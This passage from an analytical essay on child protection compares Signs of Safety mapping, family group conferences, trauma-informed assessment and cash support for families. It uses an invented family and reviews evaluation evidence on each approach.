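This method assesses both strengths and risk, so "strengths versus risk" is a misleading description of it. Turnell and Murphy call risk assessment "the defining motif of child protection practice", and blame the failure of earlier strength-based approaches partly on a refusal to take it seriously. In Western Australia, workers must reassess risk during and after every contact with a family. The California Evidence-Based Clearinghouse, which reviews child welfare programmes, describes the method as a format for comprehensive risk assessment that covers danger as well as strengths.

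In Signs of Safety, the worker, the parents and their relatives examine the family's circumstances, and they can revise their conclusion at the next meeting. They can use facts that no database holds, but their judgements lack the consistency of an actuarial tool, which applies a fixed rule.

An agency could use a score to help decide which referrals to investigate and a map to guide the work that follows. A worker who treated the score as a danger statement would create problems, because the score does not describe what anyone fears will happen to the child.

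### The invented family on the map

The worker who visits the invented family already has most of the facts. The map puts them to a different use from the checklist.

| Fact | On the invented checklist | On the map |
|---|---|---|
| The child is often hungry and absent | Two points, for a neglect report and poor physical care | Past harm, if the worker confirms it and its effect on the child |
| The mother has depression and receives treatment | One point | A complicating factor, with the treatment as a strength |
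| The mother spent part of her childhood in foster care | One point, for maltreatment as a child | A complicating factor if it affects her care or her trust in the agency |
| The agency screened out an earlier referral | No points | Not past harm, because nobody confirmed it |
| The mother left a violent partner three months ago | One point, for violence in the past year | Past harm by him, and possibly existing safety created by her |
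| The grandmother collects the child most days | No item | A strength, and possibly existing safety |

The checklist and the map differ most in how they record the mother's departure. The checklist gives the household the same point no matter who was violent or who ended it. The map records the violence as the former partner's behaviour, and the mother's leaving him as a step she took to protect her child. In Western Australia, workers ask a parent who has experienced violence how she has kept the children safe despite it, and treat her answers as a possible foundation for the plan.

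Leaving is not yet proof of safety, because he may come back. The *Signs of Safety mapping guide* (2020) includes a helpful question: was there a time when the same thing could have happened to the children, but something prevented it? If the mother replies that he came to the door in the second month, and that she kept it locked, rang her neighbour and called the police, the worker can record this as existing safety. If he has not tried to return, the three months do not show whether she would keep him out.

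The worker also has to avoid making matters worse. The WA Government advises separate meetings when bringing people together could increase the danger. A worker who makes a plan with a violent father should discuss it with the mother before it is final, in case he has used it to keep control over her. For example, a rule that he collects the child from her door every Saturday may look like responsible fatherhood but give him a weekly chance to threaten her.

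The worker should also look more closely at the grandmother's help. She collects the child in the afternoon, so she may well provide a meal, which would protect the child from hunger if it is reliable. Her help is a strength, but it does not yet address the absences, because the child misses school in the morning, when she is not there. The worker should also find out whose mother she is. If she is the mother's own mother, the worker needs to know why her daughter went into foster care. If she is the former partner's mother, he may be able to reach the child through her.

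Suppose the worker learns that food runs short at the end of the month and that the mother is too depressed to get up some mornings. One danger statement might read: "The worker and the teacher are worried that when Mum cannot get up or the food runs out, her child will go hungry and miss school, and will get ill or fall behind." A separate statement about the former partner would include the mother among the people who are worried: "The worker and Mum are worried that he will come back and hurt her, and that her child will be frightened or hurt too."

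The safety goal for the hunger and absences could be that the child eats breakfast and arrives at school on time every day for three months, including on the mother's bad days. It would not mention her depression treatment. Suppose the mother rates her child's safety at 7, the grandmother at 5 and the worker at 4. The grandmother explains that by nine o'clock she still does not know whether the child has left for school, and that a text message each morning would raise her rating to 6. A message costs nothing, and if none arrives, she can walk over and take the child to school herself.

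The method is built around identifying which parental behaviour has to change, so it does not deal well with a shortage of money. The worker can list the shortage as a complicating factor and write "apply for food assistance" under next steps, but whether the help arrives depends on the agency, not on the mother's strengths.

### Filling in the form without the thinking

An agency can follow the procedures of strength-based practice and keep its old habits. Wise describes team meetings in which social workers rated the risk to a child from 0 to 10 without considering what help the family had received or how the family had responded. The workers were still acting as experts judging a family from outside. In Wise's view, this is more likely where paperwork dominates, because filling in forms then replaces conversation about what a family can do. The same could easily happen with the invented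 family if a worker wrote "supportive grandmother" in the middle column and never asked what she does in the mornings.

Baginsky, Moriarty and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Signs of Safety in 10 pilots*, found related problems in ten English councils. Managers and social workers liked the method, but some social workers said they lacked the time to apply it as thoroughly as they wished. The councils reported good progress in using the tools and plain language, but some of their weakest progress in building constructive relationships with families and spending enough time with the adults, which the method's developers regard as its foundation. Thirty-one per cent of the social workers had difficulty using the method with some families, and 20 per cent said that in some cases they would not use it.

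Poor practice of this kind makes the method hard to evaluate, though it doesn't refute the argument for starting from strengths. A completed map doesn't show how well the worker used it. A review for the What Works Centre for Children's Social Care found no effect on the number of children entering care, but the evidence was very weak.

### How a family group conference works

Professionals lead the planning in Signs of Safety, but in a family group conference they leave the room while the family writes the plan. Family group conferencing draws on Māori culture and began as a response to the large number of Māori children whom New Zealand had placed in state institutions. About 30 countries now use it.

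The English procedure, set out in Family Rights Group's *What is a Family Group Conference?*, begins when a social worker or another professional refers the family. A coordinator who has had no previous involvement with the family then prepares the meeting. Most of the work takes place at this stage, which Family Rights Group's *Family group conferences* divides into eight steps. The coordinator:

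1. asks the referrer about the concerns, and meets the child, the parents and the wider family;
2. obtains the agreement of a parent or another person with parental responsibility, or of the young person if aged 16 or 17;
3. asks how the child would like to take part;
4. helps the parents decide whom to invite;
5. arranges a time and place that suit the family, and food;
6. meets the relatives and friends to explain the concerns and agree ground rules;
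7. finds an advocate for the child, or for an adult who needs help to speak;
8. prepares the professionals, who must state any bottom line for the child's safety.

If one guest might endanger another, the coordinator can hold two conferences or ask one person to send their views in writing. In Devon County Council's *Family group conferences*, the parents and young people also sign an agreement on what information to share, and nobody may introduce new information on the day.

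The conference has three stages. First, the professionals explain their concerns and answer questions. They and the coordinator then leave, and the family makes its plan in private, with the child's advocate present if the family agrees. Finally, the family presents the plan to the referrer, who should accept it if it is legal and safe and meets the bottom line. The coordinator offers a review, usually after about three months. If the relatives cannot agree, they can return to private discussion or meet again. If they still disagree, the coordinator records their different views.

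In the invented case, the mother could invite the grandmother, a friend and the neighbour, and leave out her former partner. The agency's bottom line might be that the child eats every morning, goes to school and has no unplanned contact with the former partner. The family would decide who does what. The grandmother might make breakfast on weekdays, with the neighbour as a backup. The worker could reject the plan if it left the child in danger, but not just because she preferred another option, such as a breakfast club.

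The agency therefore sets the minimum requirements and lets the family choose how to meet them. How much freedom this leaves the family depends on those requirements. The *Shared Decision Making Rapid Realist Review*, a study of family meetings from Cardiff University, warns that meetings in child protection cases are less flexible, which may make the plans less inventive and rule out some ways of keeping a child at home.

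Since 15 July 2026, English councils have had to offer parents a "family group decision-making meeting" before applying for a care or supervision order. If one parent accepts, the council must hold the meeting before applying. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* defines the meeting as one where the family network discusses the child's welfare and makes a proposal. The definition does not require an independent coordinator or private family time, so a council can comply without holding a full family group conference.

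In the January 2025 debate on the bill, an MP who supported such meetings objected to making the offer compulsory. The MP feared that once the meetings became a legal right, people would use the courts to delay decisions when a child needed to leave a dangerous family quickly (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Act partly meets this concern, since a council may skip the meeting if it would not be in the child's best interests. The duty also does not cover emergency protection orders, which come under a different part of the law. A cautious council could still hold a meeting it considers unwise in order to avoid a legal challenge.

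A legal duty to offer a meeting does not ensure that one takes place. Foundations' *New research reveals uneven access to Family Group Conferences* reports that, across 92 English councils, only 53 per cent of the children referred in 2023/24 had a conference. Only about one referral in ten came just before care proceedings. A randomised trial described in Foundations' *Family group conferencing* found that conferences at this stage can keep children out of care. Families told the researchers that stigma, delays, bad experiences with social care and fear of conflict between relatives had put them off. They were more willing to take part when they had a good relationship with the person who referred them.

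## The case for trauma-informed assessment

The mother in the invented family spent part of her childhood in foster care, so a social worker may remind her of the people who took her from home. Trauma-informed assessment means taking such experiences into account when judging a family's safety and needs. Trauma here is living through or witnessing something that a person perceives as frightening, violent or dangerous. Supporters argue that workers who ignore trauma misread parents and children, offer the wrong help and can add to the harm.

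### Origins

The approach grew out of the Adverse Childhood Experiences (ACE) study, which Vincent Felitti, Robert Anda and colleagues published in 1998. They asked American adults about abuse and serious problems at home during childhood, and compared the answers with their health. The more kinds of adversity people reported, the more health problems they tended to have. Research in the UK and elsewhere later found the same pattern, as Bunting, Montgomery and colleagues note in *Trauma Informed Child Welfare Systems* (2019).

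The usual ACE questionnaire now covers ten experiences: physical, sexual and emotional abuse, physical and emotional neglect, domestic violence, and a parent's substance abuse, mental illness, imprisonment or separation. A person's ACE score is how many of these they have had.

Congress set up the National Child Traumatic Stress Network in 2000, and the network's training materials spread through American child welfare. In 2011 the Administration for Children and Families, which now pays states to try out predictive models, began funding five-year projects on trauma screening, staff training and treatment. The federal Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018 then required trauma-informed services for families in the system. The act did not define "trauma-informed", and *Trauma-informed care for children involved with the child welfare system* (Zhang, Conner and colleagues, 2021) gives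 this as one reason why agencies do such different things under that name.

### What changes in an assessment

Supporters often describe the change as asking "What happened to you?" instead of "What is wrong with you?" Bunting and colleagues point out that professionals usually know what led to a referral but may know little about the family's earlier trauma, or may not connect it with a child's present behaviour. If a teacher describes a six-year-old as restless and defiant, a trauma-informed worker would also ask whether the child has learned to listen for shouting, or refuses to leave for school because they fear what will happen to their mother.

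Workers also learn to interpret a parent's behaviour towards them differently. *What works to prevent care entry and support reunification?*, a 2026 briefing from Newcastle by McGovern, Smiles and colleagues that draws on 107 sources, describes how a social worker can misread a traumatised mother. The threat of losing her child and the feeling of being watched may lead her to avoid the social worker or to disclose far too much. The social worker takes this as a sign of dishonesty or danger and watches her more closely, which frightens her further.

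The most common guidance for the interview comes from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, a US federal agency. *Trauma-Informed Care* (Nguyen-Feng, Behrens and Butler, 2025) lists the agency's six principles: safety; trustworthiness and transparency; peer support; collaboration; empowerment, voice and choice; and attention to cultural, historical and gender issues. These are too general for a worker to follow without further detail. On a first visit to the invented family, they might mean that the worker explains why she has come and what she has the power to decide, asks before opening the kitchen cupboards, lets the mother have a friend present, and warns her before bringing up the former partner. The worker should also be honest that the mother can make some choices, such as where to sit, but cannot stop the referral.

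None of this requires the mother to talk about her childhood. The American Academy of Family Physicians advises doctors to treat trauma-informed care as a universal precaution, using it with every patient whether or not they know the patient's history. A social worker can do the same.

The approach also requires agencies to recognise the harm they can do themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that children may suffer further trauma from investigation, removal and moves between foster homes. A worker therefore has to weigh the likely harm of removal against the danger at home. An Allegheny score cannot help with that comparison, because it estimates the likelihood of removal, not its effect on the child. The comparison does not always favour keeping families together, since a child who stays in a violent home may suffer more trauma there.

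### The mother's foster care history

The mother's childhood history added a point to her score on the invented checklist. A trauma-informed worker can accept the statistical link behind that point and also use the history as a reason to ask her what she remembers of social workers, what she wants to be different for her own child, and whether anything about the current investigation frightens her.

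Suppose a mother does not answer the door on the worker's first visit, and on the second talks for an hour about the foster homes she lived in as a child. A worker might write "uncooperative" after the first visit and "unstable" after the second. Fear would explain both just as well. But a mother who is hiding something may also not answer the door, and the worker cannot tell from her manner which explanation is right. Her manner is therefore weak evidence either way, and the worker needs to find out whether the child eats breakfast, how often the child gets to school and what the child's grandmother has seen.

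Answering openly is risky for the mother. If she tells the worker that a parent beat her, and the agency did not already know, her answer may add a point to her risk score. The same disclosure could count as a strength on the Arkansas needs form. To be transparent, the worker would have to tell her which forms her answers will go into, and some parents would then say less.

### Screening, treatment and agency-wide change

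Agencies use "trauma-informed" for three different activities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Trauma screening uses a short set of questions to identify children who may need a fuller assessment. *Implementation and Mental Health Outcomes of a Service Cascade* describes how it worked in Gateway CALL, a Colorado project. When a case opened, the intake worker visited the home with a tablet and gave the parents, and any child aged 13 or over, two questionnaires, one on traumatic events and one on symptoms. If a child scored above the threshold on either, the software alerted mental health clinicians based at the agency, who interviewed the child and caregiver and obtained records of past treatment.

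Whether a child screens positive can depend partly on local services. In *The decision sampling framework*, a child welfare official explains that Colorado let counties set their own thresholds because some had far fewer services than others and did not want to overwhelm their mental health centres. This may be a reasonable way to ration clinicians' time, but two children with identical answers could get different results in different counties.

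Trauma treatment is therapy for a child or parent who already has symptoms. Trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy is a common form. *Trauma Informed Care*, the 2024 public draft of a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes such therapies as having the strongest evidence in the field. But their success in treating symptoms does not show that a social worker who knows about trauma will judge a family more accurately.

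Agency-wide change involves training everyone from managers to foster parents, rewriting policies and building links with mental health services. Most of the evaluations in child welfare cover programmes like this, which often also include screening and treatment. When one succeeds or fails, researchers can rarely tell which part was responsible.

### Evaluations of whole agencies

Bunting and colleagues found 21 papers on 17 agency-wide initiatives, all in the United States. Evaluators tested staff training in nine of these and always reported that staff knew more or felt more confident afterwards. But the staff mostly rated themselves, and nobody independently observed their work with families. Only eight of the 17 initiatives reported results for children or families. These were generally encouraging, with fewer behaviour problems and more stable placements, but most studies were small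 and had no comparison group. Families often enter the system in a crisis, so some would have improved anyway.

The largest evaluation is of the Massachusetts Child Trauma Project, which ran from 2011 to 2016. The project trained child welfare staff and foster parents, spread three trauma therapies through local mental health agencies, and set up teams to coordinate the services. *The Impact of a Statewide Trauma-Informed Child Welfare Initiative on Children's Permanency* (Barto, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) compared 55,145 children in the north and west of the state, where child welfare offices had joined the project, with 36,108 in Boston and the south, where they had not. The study followed the children for a year.

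| Outcome | Children in the project, against the comparison group |
|---|---|
| All maltreatment reports, substantiated or not | More |
| A substantiated report | 15 per cent lower odds |
| Any placement away from home | No clear difference |
| Number of placements | About 6 per cent more |
| Adoption | 21 per cent higher odds |
| Guardianship | No clear difference |
| Return home | No clear difference |

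Bunting and colleagues suggest that trained workers and therapists may have noticed and reported more problems, which would explain the extra reports and placements. That is plausible, but the same reasoning weakens the best result, the lower odds of a report being substantiated. The workers who make that decision had also been trained, so the lower odds could reflect less maltreatment or a different judgement of the same facts.

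The two groups also differed from the start. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of programme evaluations, 23 per cent of the comparison children were Black, compared with 9 per cent of those in the project, and the project's children had more earlier reports, averaging 2.7 compared with 2.3. Barto and colleagues gave more weight to children who resembled those in the other group, which corrects for recorded differences but not for unrecorded ones such as local court practices. The researchers also could not tell which children had received therapy, so the average result could have hidden a benefit to those who had.

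CrimeSolutions rates the project "Ineffective". "Mixed" would describe the results better, but they give little support to the hope that trauma-informed agencies will send more children home.

A New Hampshire study had a stronger design but weaker measures. Researchers matched ten child welfare offices in pairs and randomly chose which office in each pair would start first with trauma screening, staff training and consultant visits. *Effectiveness of a trauma-informed care initiative in a state child welfare system*, by Jankowski, Schifferdecker and colleagues (2018), reports only what staff said about their own practice. The first offices did not improve. According to a summary in the Scottish Government's *Enablers and barriers to trauma-informed systems, organisations and workforces*, they did better than the others for a time only because the offices still waiting got worse. The researchers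 thought the programme might have helped the first group avoid a similar decline during the state's opioid crisis, but the data can neither confirm nor rule this out.

### Pooled results and the 2025 review

Zhang and colleagues pooled 15 studies of children involved with child welfare and found an average improvement in wellbeing of 0.47 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.67). The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between children, and an improvement of about half of one is usually considered moderate. The separate average improvements for post-traumatic stress, behaviour problems and other psychological measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.52.

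These figures probably overstate the effect. For consistency, Zhang and colleagues measured only how much the participating children changed between the start and end of the programme, even where a study had a control group, so the figures include any natural recovery. They also left out the Massachusetts comparison because its size would have given it about 60 per cent of the weight. The average effect was 0.71 in studies with fewer than 30 children and 0.37 in those with more than 100, a pattern that often appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

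AHRQ's reviewers set a higher standard and excluded simple before-and-after studies. They found 12 studies across health and social services, including the Massachusetts project, and judged all of them at high risk of bias. According to Nguyen-Feng and colleagues' summary of the final 2025 review, the evidence was insufficient to reach a conclusion about any outcome. The draft review lists seven child welfare studies, four of them in residential settings such as juvenile detention, and notes that researchers had collected almost no information on harms. After more than a decade of federal funding, supporters cannot yet point to a reliable benefit, although insufficient evidence does not mean that the approach failed.

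*Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs (2025)*, another meta-analysis from the same year, was much more favourable. It pooled 13 randomised trials and found large effects, 0.72 for programmes aimed at staff and 1.03 for those aimed at the people staff serve. The trials came from many kinds of service, and the paper emphasises improvements in knowledge, skills, awareness and mental health. Learning more about trauma is a reasonable first step for child protection workers, but gains in knowledge do not show that their decisions will improve.

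Very little of this research tests assessment. *Trauma-responsive child welfare services* (Topitzes, Grove and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. It evaluates a programme at a private agency in the American Midwest that combined trauma-informed assessment with training, case planning and expert advice. The study compared 321 children in the programme with 277 who received the usual service. Children in the programme did better at reaching a permanent home, but they were no safer. Children were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and assessment was only one part of the programme.

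The largest effect in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, 1.66, comes from a study of screening alone. It compared 52 young children who entered care before an agency introduced a questionnaire with 42 who entered afterwards. The screening was meant to find more children with social and emotional difficulties, so the result probably shows that a nurse found more of them, which is useful but different from improving the children's wellbeing. No study in these reviews tests whether trauma-informed workers are better at identifying children in danger.

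### Counting adverse experiences

Trauma-informed assessment draws much of its authority from the ACE study, which also produced a score that is easy to misuse. Many clinics now add up a patient's adverse experiences and treat a score of four or more as "high risk". California's programme had recorded over 3.6 million screenings by March 2024, according to *Perinatal interventions for parents with exposure to adverse childhood experiences*. Supporters hope that screening will reveal adversity early and lead to help. But a score used to predict a person's future from past adversity measures deficits, much like the checklists that trauma-informed workers criticise.

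A count of adverse childhood experiences is also a poor predictor of an individual's later health. *Population vs Individual Prediction of Poor Health* (Baldwin, Caspi and colleagues, 2021) used two studies that followed children from birth, one in Britain and one in New Zealand. In the British group, 56 per cent of those with four or more adverse experiences had a mental health problem at 18, against 33 per cent of those with none. Some of this substantial difference remained after the researchers allowed for sex, family income and status, and earlier health. Yet the count was little better than chance at distinguishing those who had a problem from those who did not (the area under the curve was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance).

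Of the 259 children with high ACE scores, 146 had a mental health problem at 18 and 113 did not. Among the 659 with a score of zero, 216 had one. A service that helped only the high scorers would have reached 146 people with a mental health problem and missed 216 who had no recorded adversity. Health officials can reasonably use ACE scores to estimate how much help a district will need, but the scores are of little use for deciding which child should get it.

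Meehan, Lewis and Danese (2026), in *Debate*, add that the original study's cut-off of four was largely ad hoc. Every experience counts the same, regardless of how long it lasted or how severe it was. One child can score four through physical, sexual and emotional abuse and neglect, and another through a divorce and a relative's mental illness, drug use and imprisonment, though they need very different help. The questionnaire also does not cover poverty, bullying or the presence of a supportive relative. Anda, who helped lead the original study, has since called the score a "relatively crude measure" in *Inside the Adverse Childhood Experience Score*, written with Porter and Brown (2020).

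The scoring can produce a perverse result, as the child in the invented family shows. Violence at home counts as one point, the mother's depression as a second, and physical neglect as a third if the worker confirms it. The parents' separation adds a fourth if the former partner is the child's father. The mother's decision to leave a violent man would then move her child into the high-risk group, and the grandmother's help would not move the child out of it.

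The same objection applies when agencies build trauma into their own scores, as one US agency does with a tool called 7ei. It does not apply to every question about trauma. *Screening for Trauma in Pediatric Primary Care* (Keeshin, Byrne and colleagues, 2020) recommends that doctors ask about present symptoms, daily functioning, suicidal thoughts and any continuing danger, as well as past events. The answers lead to a particular response, such as therapy for nightmares or a call to the police. Meehan and colleagues also favour a trauma-informed approach to risk assessment, and think it could help staff respond to adversity without classifying individual patients.

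Child protection agencies could follow the same rule by using a parent's history to decide how to conduct the interview and what help to offer, while keeping it out of any score that predicts what she will do. They would lose some predictive information, since actuarial tools use a parent's own maltreatment as a predictor. Developers could measure the loss by removing the item and retesting the tool.

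### The mother's trauma and the child's safety

A worker who understands the mother's trauma still has to decide whether her child is safe. McGovern and colleagues found that support from one trusted practitioner can give a mother enough stability to deal with her own needs, but that her progress may not convince social workers that the risk to the child has fallen. In the invented family, the mother might sleep better, attend every therapy session and start to trust her worker while the child continues to miss breakfast, and the social worker would be right to remain concerned.

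The usual alternative is a plan that several agencies carry out together. Sharing the monitoring and responsibility reassures the professionals, but mothers often experience a succession of services as intrusive and threatening. Professionals who respond to their own anxiety by adding visits may therefore bring back the avoidance that worried them.

McGovern and colleagues propose a "neutral outsider", someone both sides see as independent and fair. This person helps the social worker understand the mother's behaviour, helps the mother understand the concerns about her child, and holds everyone to the plan. In the invented case, the outsider might explain to the worker why the mother did not open the door, and tell the mother plainly that therapy will not resolve the concern about breakfast. The agency might also have to drop a visit that serves no purpose.

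The briefing draws on published research and the views of mothers and practitioners to explain how such a role could work, but it does not report how many children the role keeps at home. Much would depend on whom the outsider answers to. If the agency pays the outsider and can demand her notes, the mother has good reason to treat her as another social worker.

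## The case that material help and consent matter more than assessment

Some critics of child protection would find it reasonable for the mother to distrust an outsider paid by the agency. They reject both risk-based and strength-based assessment, because the agency asking the questions can also take her child. They think a family that is short of food should get food and be able to accept it without risking an investigation.

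### Coercion and blame

Parents who know that an agency can go to court are not really free to decline its services, whether the worker uses a risk checklist or a Signs of Safety map. In Laris's (2026) article *Child Welfare's Legitimacy Crisis*, Jill Duerr Berrick points out that the US Supreme Court treats parents' rights as fundamental, so the state needs strong grounds to intrude on a family.

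Critics also object that assessment makes poverty look like a parent's failing. Tremblett (2025), in *Beyond risk*, recalls having to investigate reports of "physical neglect" that concerned food, clothing or housing when she was a child welfare worker in Canada. The usual advice to parents was to find work or keep a budget, but jobs and affordable childcare were scarce, and budgeting could not help a parent who had no money. Academics call this shift of responsibility from the state to individuals "responsibilization". Tremblett adds that it falls mostly on mothers, whom agencies expect to shield their children from men's violence.

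The same objection applies to strength-based work. In the invented example, the family's map describes the mother more kindly than the checklist does, but she and the grandmother still have to solve the problem, and no one is required to raise the family's income.

Abolitionists such as the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts go further. They see child protection as a way of policing poor, Black and Indigenous families under the cover of offering support. They want to dismantle the system and build other ways of keeping children safe.

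### The social model and relationship-based work

In England, Featherstone, Gupta and colleagues make a less radical proposal in *Let's stop feeding the risk monster*. They borrow the social model of disability, which locates much of the problem outside the person, so the remedy for a wheelchair user facing stairs is a ramp. Applied to child protection, the model means looking for the economic, environmental and cultural barriers that stop parents from caring for their children as they would wish. In their introduction to a book on the model, some of the same academics listed the rising number of children in care alongside food bank use and overcrowded housing (Featherstone, Gupta and colleagues, 2018).

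Tremblett combines this model with relationship-based work. The worker spends time in the home, asks the parents what they need and helps them get it. She may still use an assessment tool, but it comes second to the relationship.

When she tried to work this way herself, the system made it difficult. She and her supervisor talked behind a closed door about keeping a file open so that a family could keep getting transport to services. The drawback was that the family had to remain under the agency's supervision to receive it. She was most successful at getting money for families when she argued that it would cost less than foster care. Her account of the obstacles to practical help is persuasive, but one worker's memories cannot show whether that help made the children safer.

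### What affected parents and workers want

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues asked people with experience of the American system whether agencies should use predictive risk models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 participants, mostly caseworkers and parents who had been through the system. Of the 32 who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

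Many participants described help and surveillance as inseparable. After one mother called a domestic violence hotline, the agency investigated her and removed her child. Another parent said communities hide their struggles instead of asking for support. A California caseworker said a mother on welfare might receive $300 to $400 a month, while the county paid a foster parent at least $1,000.

Several participants wanted agencies to give money directly to families instead of spending it on services or software. Others asked for smaller caseloads and better training, or for researchers to use the data to examine the agencies themselves. One participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, said that six open cases on a family meant the system had failed to help six times.

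Participants disagreed about abolition. All four child welfare workers in one workshop favoured it at the end, though two of them would have kept the predictive tools. Some parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it rather than abolish it. Not everyone shared the objection to strengths language either, as ten participants wanted models, or the system as a whole, to pay more attention to families' strengths.

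Stapleton and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and an organisation for affected parents, so the percentages are weak evidence about parents or workers in general. The workshops are better evidence of why a parent might avoid asking for help. They included only one former foster youth and one adoptee, and nobody under 18, so the people the system is meant to protect had very little say.

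### Does money reduce maltreatment?

Poor families come to agencies' attention far more often than others, but a parent's illness or addiction could cause both the poverty and the neglect. Researchers therefore look for families whose incomes differ for reasons unrelated to how they treat their children.

Rittenhouse (2023), in *Income and Child Maltreatment*, found such a difference in the tax rules. American parents can claim tax benefits for a child born by 31 December, while those whose baby arrives a few days later must wait another year. Both can claim for the same number of years in total. Rittenhouse compared first births to low-income households in California on either side of the date, leaving out those closest to it in case parents or doctors had influenced the timing.

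The December families received an average of $2,881 more during the child's first year, and their children had 8.4 per cent fewer referrals before the age of three. Each extra $1,000 corresponded to 2.9 per cent fewer referrals, 4.0 per cent fewer substantiated referrals and 8.0 per cent fewer days in foster care. The benefits lasted until at least the age of eight. Rittenhouse found no similar gap around holidays that have no effect on taxes, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

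A fall in referrals could simply mean that fewer people reported these families, but the larger fall in foster care suggests that some children were better off. Among children of Black mothers, the money had no effect on referrals but substantially reduced time in foster care.

*Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect* (Bullinger, Packham and Raissian, 2023) found a larger effect from Alaska's annual oil dividend. It estimates that an extra $1,000 in the first few months of a child's life lowers the chance of a referral by age three by 2.0 percentage points, or 10 per cent.

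In a randomised experiment in the late 1990s, Wisconsin let some mothers on welfare keep all the child support that fathers paid, while others could keep only part of it. The mothers who kept it all were about 10 per cent less likely to have a screened-in report over two years, according to *Income Support Helps Families Meet Children's Needs and Reduces Child Welfare Involvement*, a 2026 review by CBPP, a research institute that campaigns for more generous benefits.

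Flint, Michigan, is one of the poorest cities in the United States. Since January 2024, a programme called Rx Kids has offered every expectant mother there $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month for the baby's first year, whatever her income. Nearly all have accepted. *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Investigations of Infant Maltreatment* (Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues, 2026) compared Flint with 21 similar Michigan cities without the programme.

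| Infants with an investigated allegation by six months | Born 2021–2023 | Born 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 21.7 per cent | 15.5 per cent | −6.2 points |
| Comparison cities | 19.5 per cent | 20.6 per cent | +1.1 points |

Subtracting one change from the other gives a fall of 7.3 points. Giving more weight to the cities and years that best matched Flint's earlier trend gives a fall of 7.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 12.9), or 32 per cent of the earlier rate. To check whether chance could explain the fall, the researchers repeated the analysis as though each comparison city in turn had introduced the payments.

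The true effect could be much smaller or larger than 7 points, because the programme covered only one city, which was not chosen at random. Substantiated allegations also fell, by 1.3 points from 4.5 per cent, as did neglect and other allegations when measured separately, but none of these falls was statistically significant. The study provides good evidence that fewer families faced an investigation, but weaker evidence that fewer babies came to harm.

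Baby's First Years, a large randomised trial, complicates the explanation. It gave 1,000 mothers below the poverty line either $333 or $20 a month from around the time of a child's birth. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* (Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) found that after three years the larger payment had raised incomes but had not significantly reduced the hardship mothers reported. It also had not improved their mental health or relationships. Mothers who received the larger payment did spend more time on activities such as reading and playing with their children. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* (Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) still found no improvement in the mothers' health or the children's physical health after four years.

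Supporters of cash payments often argue that money makes parents less stressed and therefore better able to cope. The trial gives that explanation little support, though the pandemic and its emergency benefits may have obscured the results. The researchers have not yet published results on maltreatment, so the trial does not contradict the findings on it.

Reviewers differ on how far to trust this research. *A Systematic Review of Economic and Concrete Support to Prevent Child Maltreatment* (2024), from the research centre Chapin Hall, describes 24 well-designed studies as consistently favourable. Thomas, Berger and colleagues, in *Child Welfare Involvement and Intergenerational Poverty*, call the evidence for tax-based payments only "suggestive". The Wisconsin and California results make it hard to argue that poverty merely accompanies maltreatment, but an extra $1,000 has a modest effect.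 A trial in Illinois called EmPwR, which began in 2025, is testing cash payments for families already involved with the child welfare system.

### Abuse, scarcity and refusal

Money does not prevent all harm. Even in Flint, about one baby in six had an investigated allegation after the payments began. In CBPP's review of 19 studies, the evidence was strongest for neglect and weaker for physical abuse. The few studies of sexual, psychological or emotional abuse found no significant effect. Abuse and neglect may need different remedies. William T. Grant Foundation's *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Child Maltreatment*, which describes another trial of monthly payments, notes that psychological and social programmes have worked better against abuse than against neglect.

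Somebody also has to decide who gets help when there is not enough for everyone. Tremblett acknowledges the argument that risk assessment can direct preventive services to the families who need them most. She replies that families then have to accept the label "high-risk" to get help, and that governments use this targeting to avoid paying for universal services.

Flint avoided the problem by paying everyone, which is expensive. Paying the full $7,500 for each of the 1,065 babies born there in 2024 would cost about $8 million, or $140,000 for each of the 57 infants the researchers estimate the programme kept out of the child protection system. That would be hard to defend if the money only prevented investigations, but it also paid for food and rent. Rittenhouse estimates that giving $1,000 to a low-income family with a baby could save society up to $3,094 in the long run. A government that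 cannot afford universal payments could use an income limit, which rations help without predicting how a parent will behave.

The hardest problem for a system based on consent is that the parent decides whether to accept help, while the child bears the consequences. A parent who is beating a child may turn down every offer. If a country abolished its child protection agencies, some other body would need the power to enter that home and take the child to safety, and its staff would have to judge how serious the danger was. According to Berrick, public trust in agencies depends partly on their ability to protect children. The critics therefore make a stronger case for using compulsion less often than for abolishing it.

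The Chapin Hall review describes an experiment that randomly assigned families with screened-in reports to either a traditional response or an alternative that provided more practical help. Over eight to nine years, families in the alternative group had a lower risk of new screened-in reports and of removal. The result supports offering help in place of some investigations, though the agency was still involved with both groups.

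### The invented family without an assessment

On this view, the school should have spoken to the mother before calling the hotline, or put her in touch with an organisation that could help with food and had no power to remove her child. The legal duty to report suspected neglect can make this difficult, since it also covers many of the people who might help her. According to CBPP, 28 states had some poverty exception in their legal definitions of neglect by 2025, so a mother there who could not afford food might not count as neglectful.

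If she received $500 a month, as mothers in Flint do, the food would probably last to the end of the month. She could ask the grandmother to come in the mornings without anyone entering it on a map, and nobody would need to know that she grew up in foster care. The strongest studies concern babies, but CBPP also cites research in which more generous state tax credits reduced neglect reports for children aged six to 17, though by less than for children under five.

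The money might not help her get up on her bad mornings, since the payments in Baby's First Years did not improve mothers' mental health. It would not keep her former partner away either, although it could pay for a new lock or a move. She could turn down treatment for her depression without losing the money.

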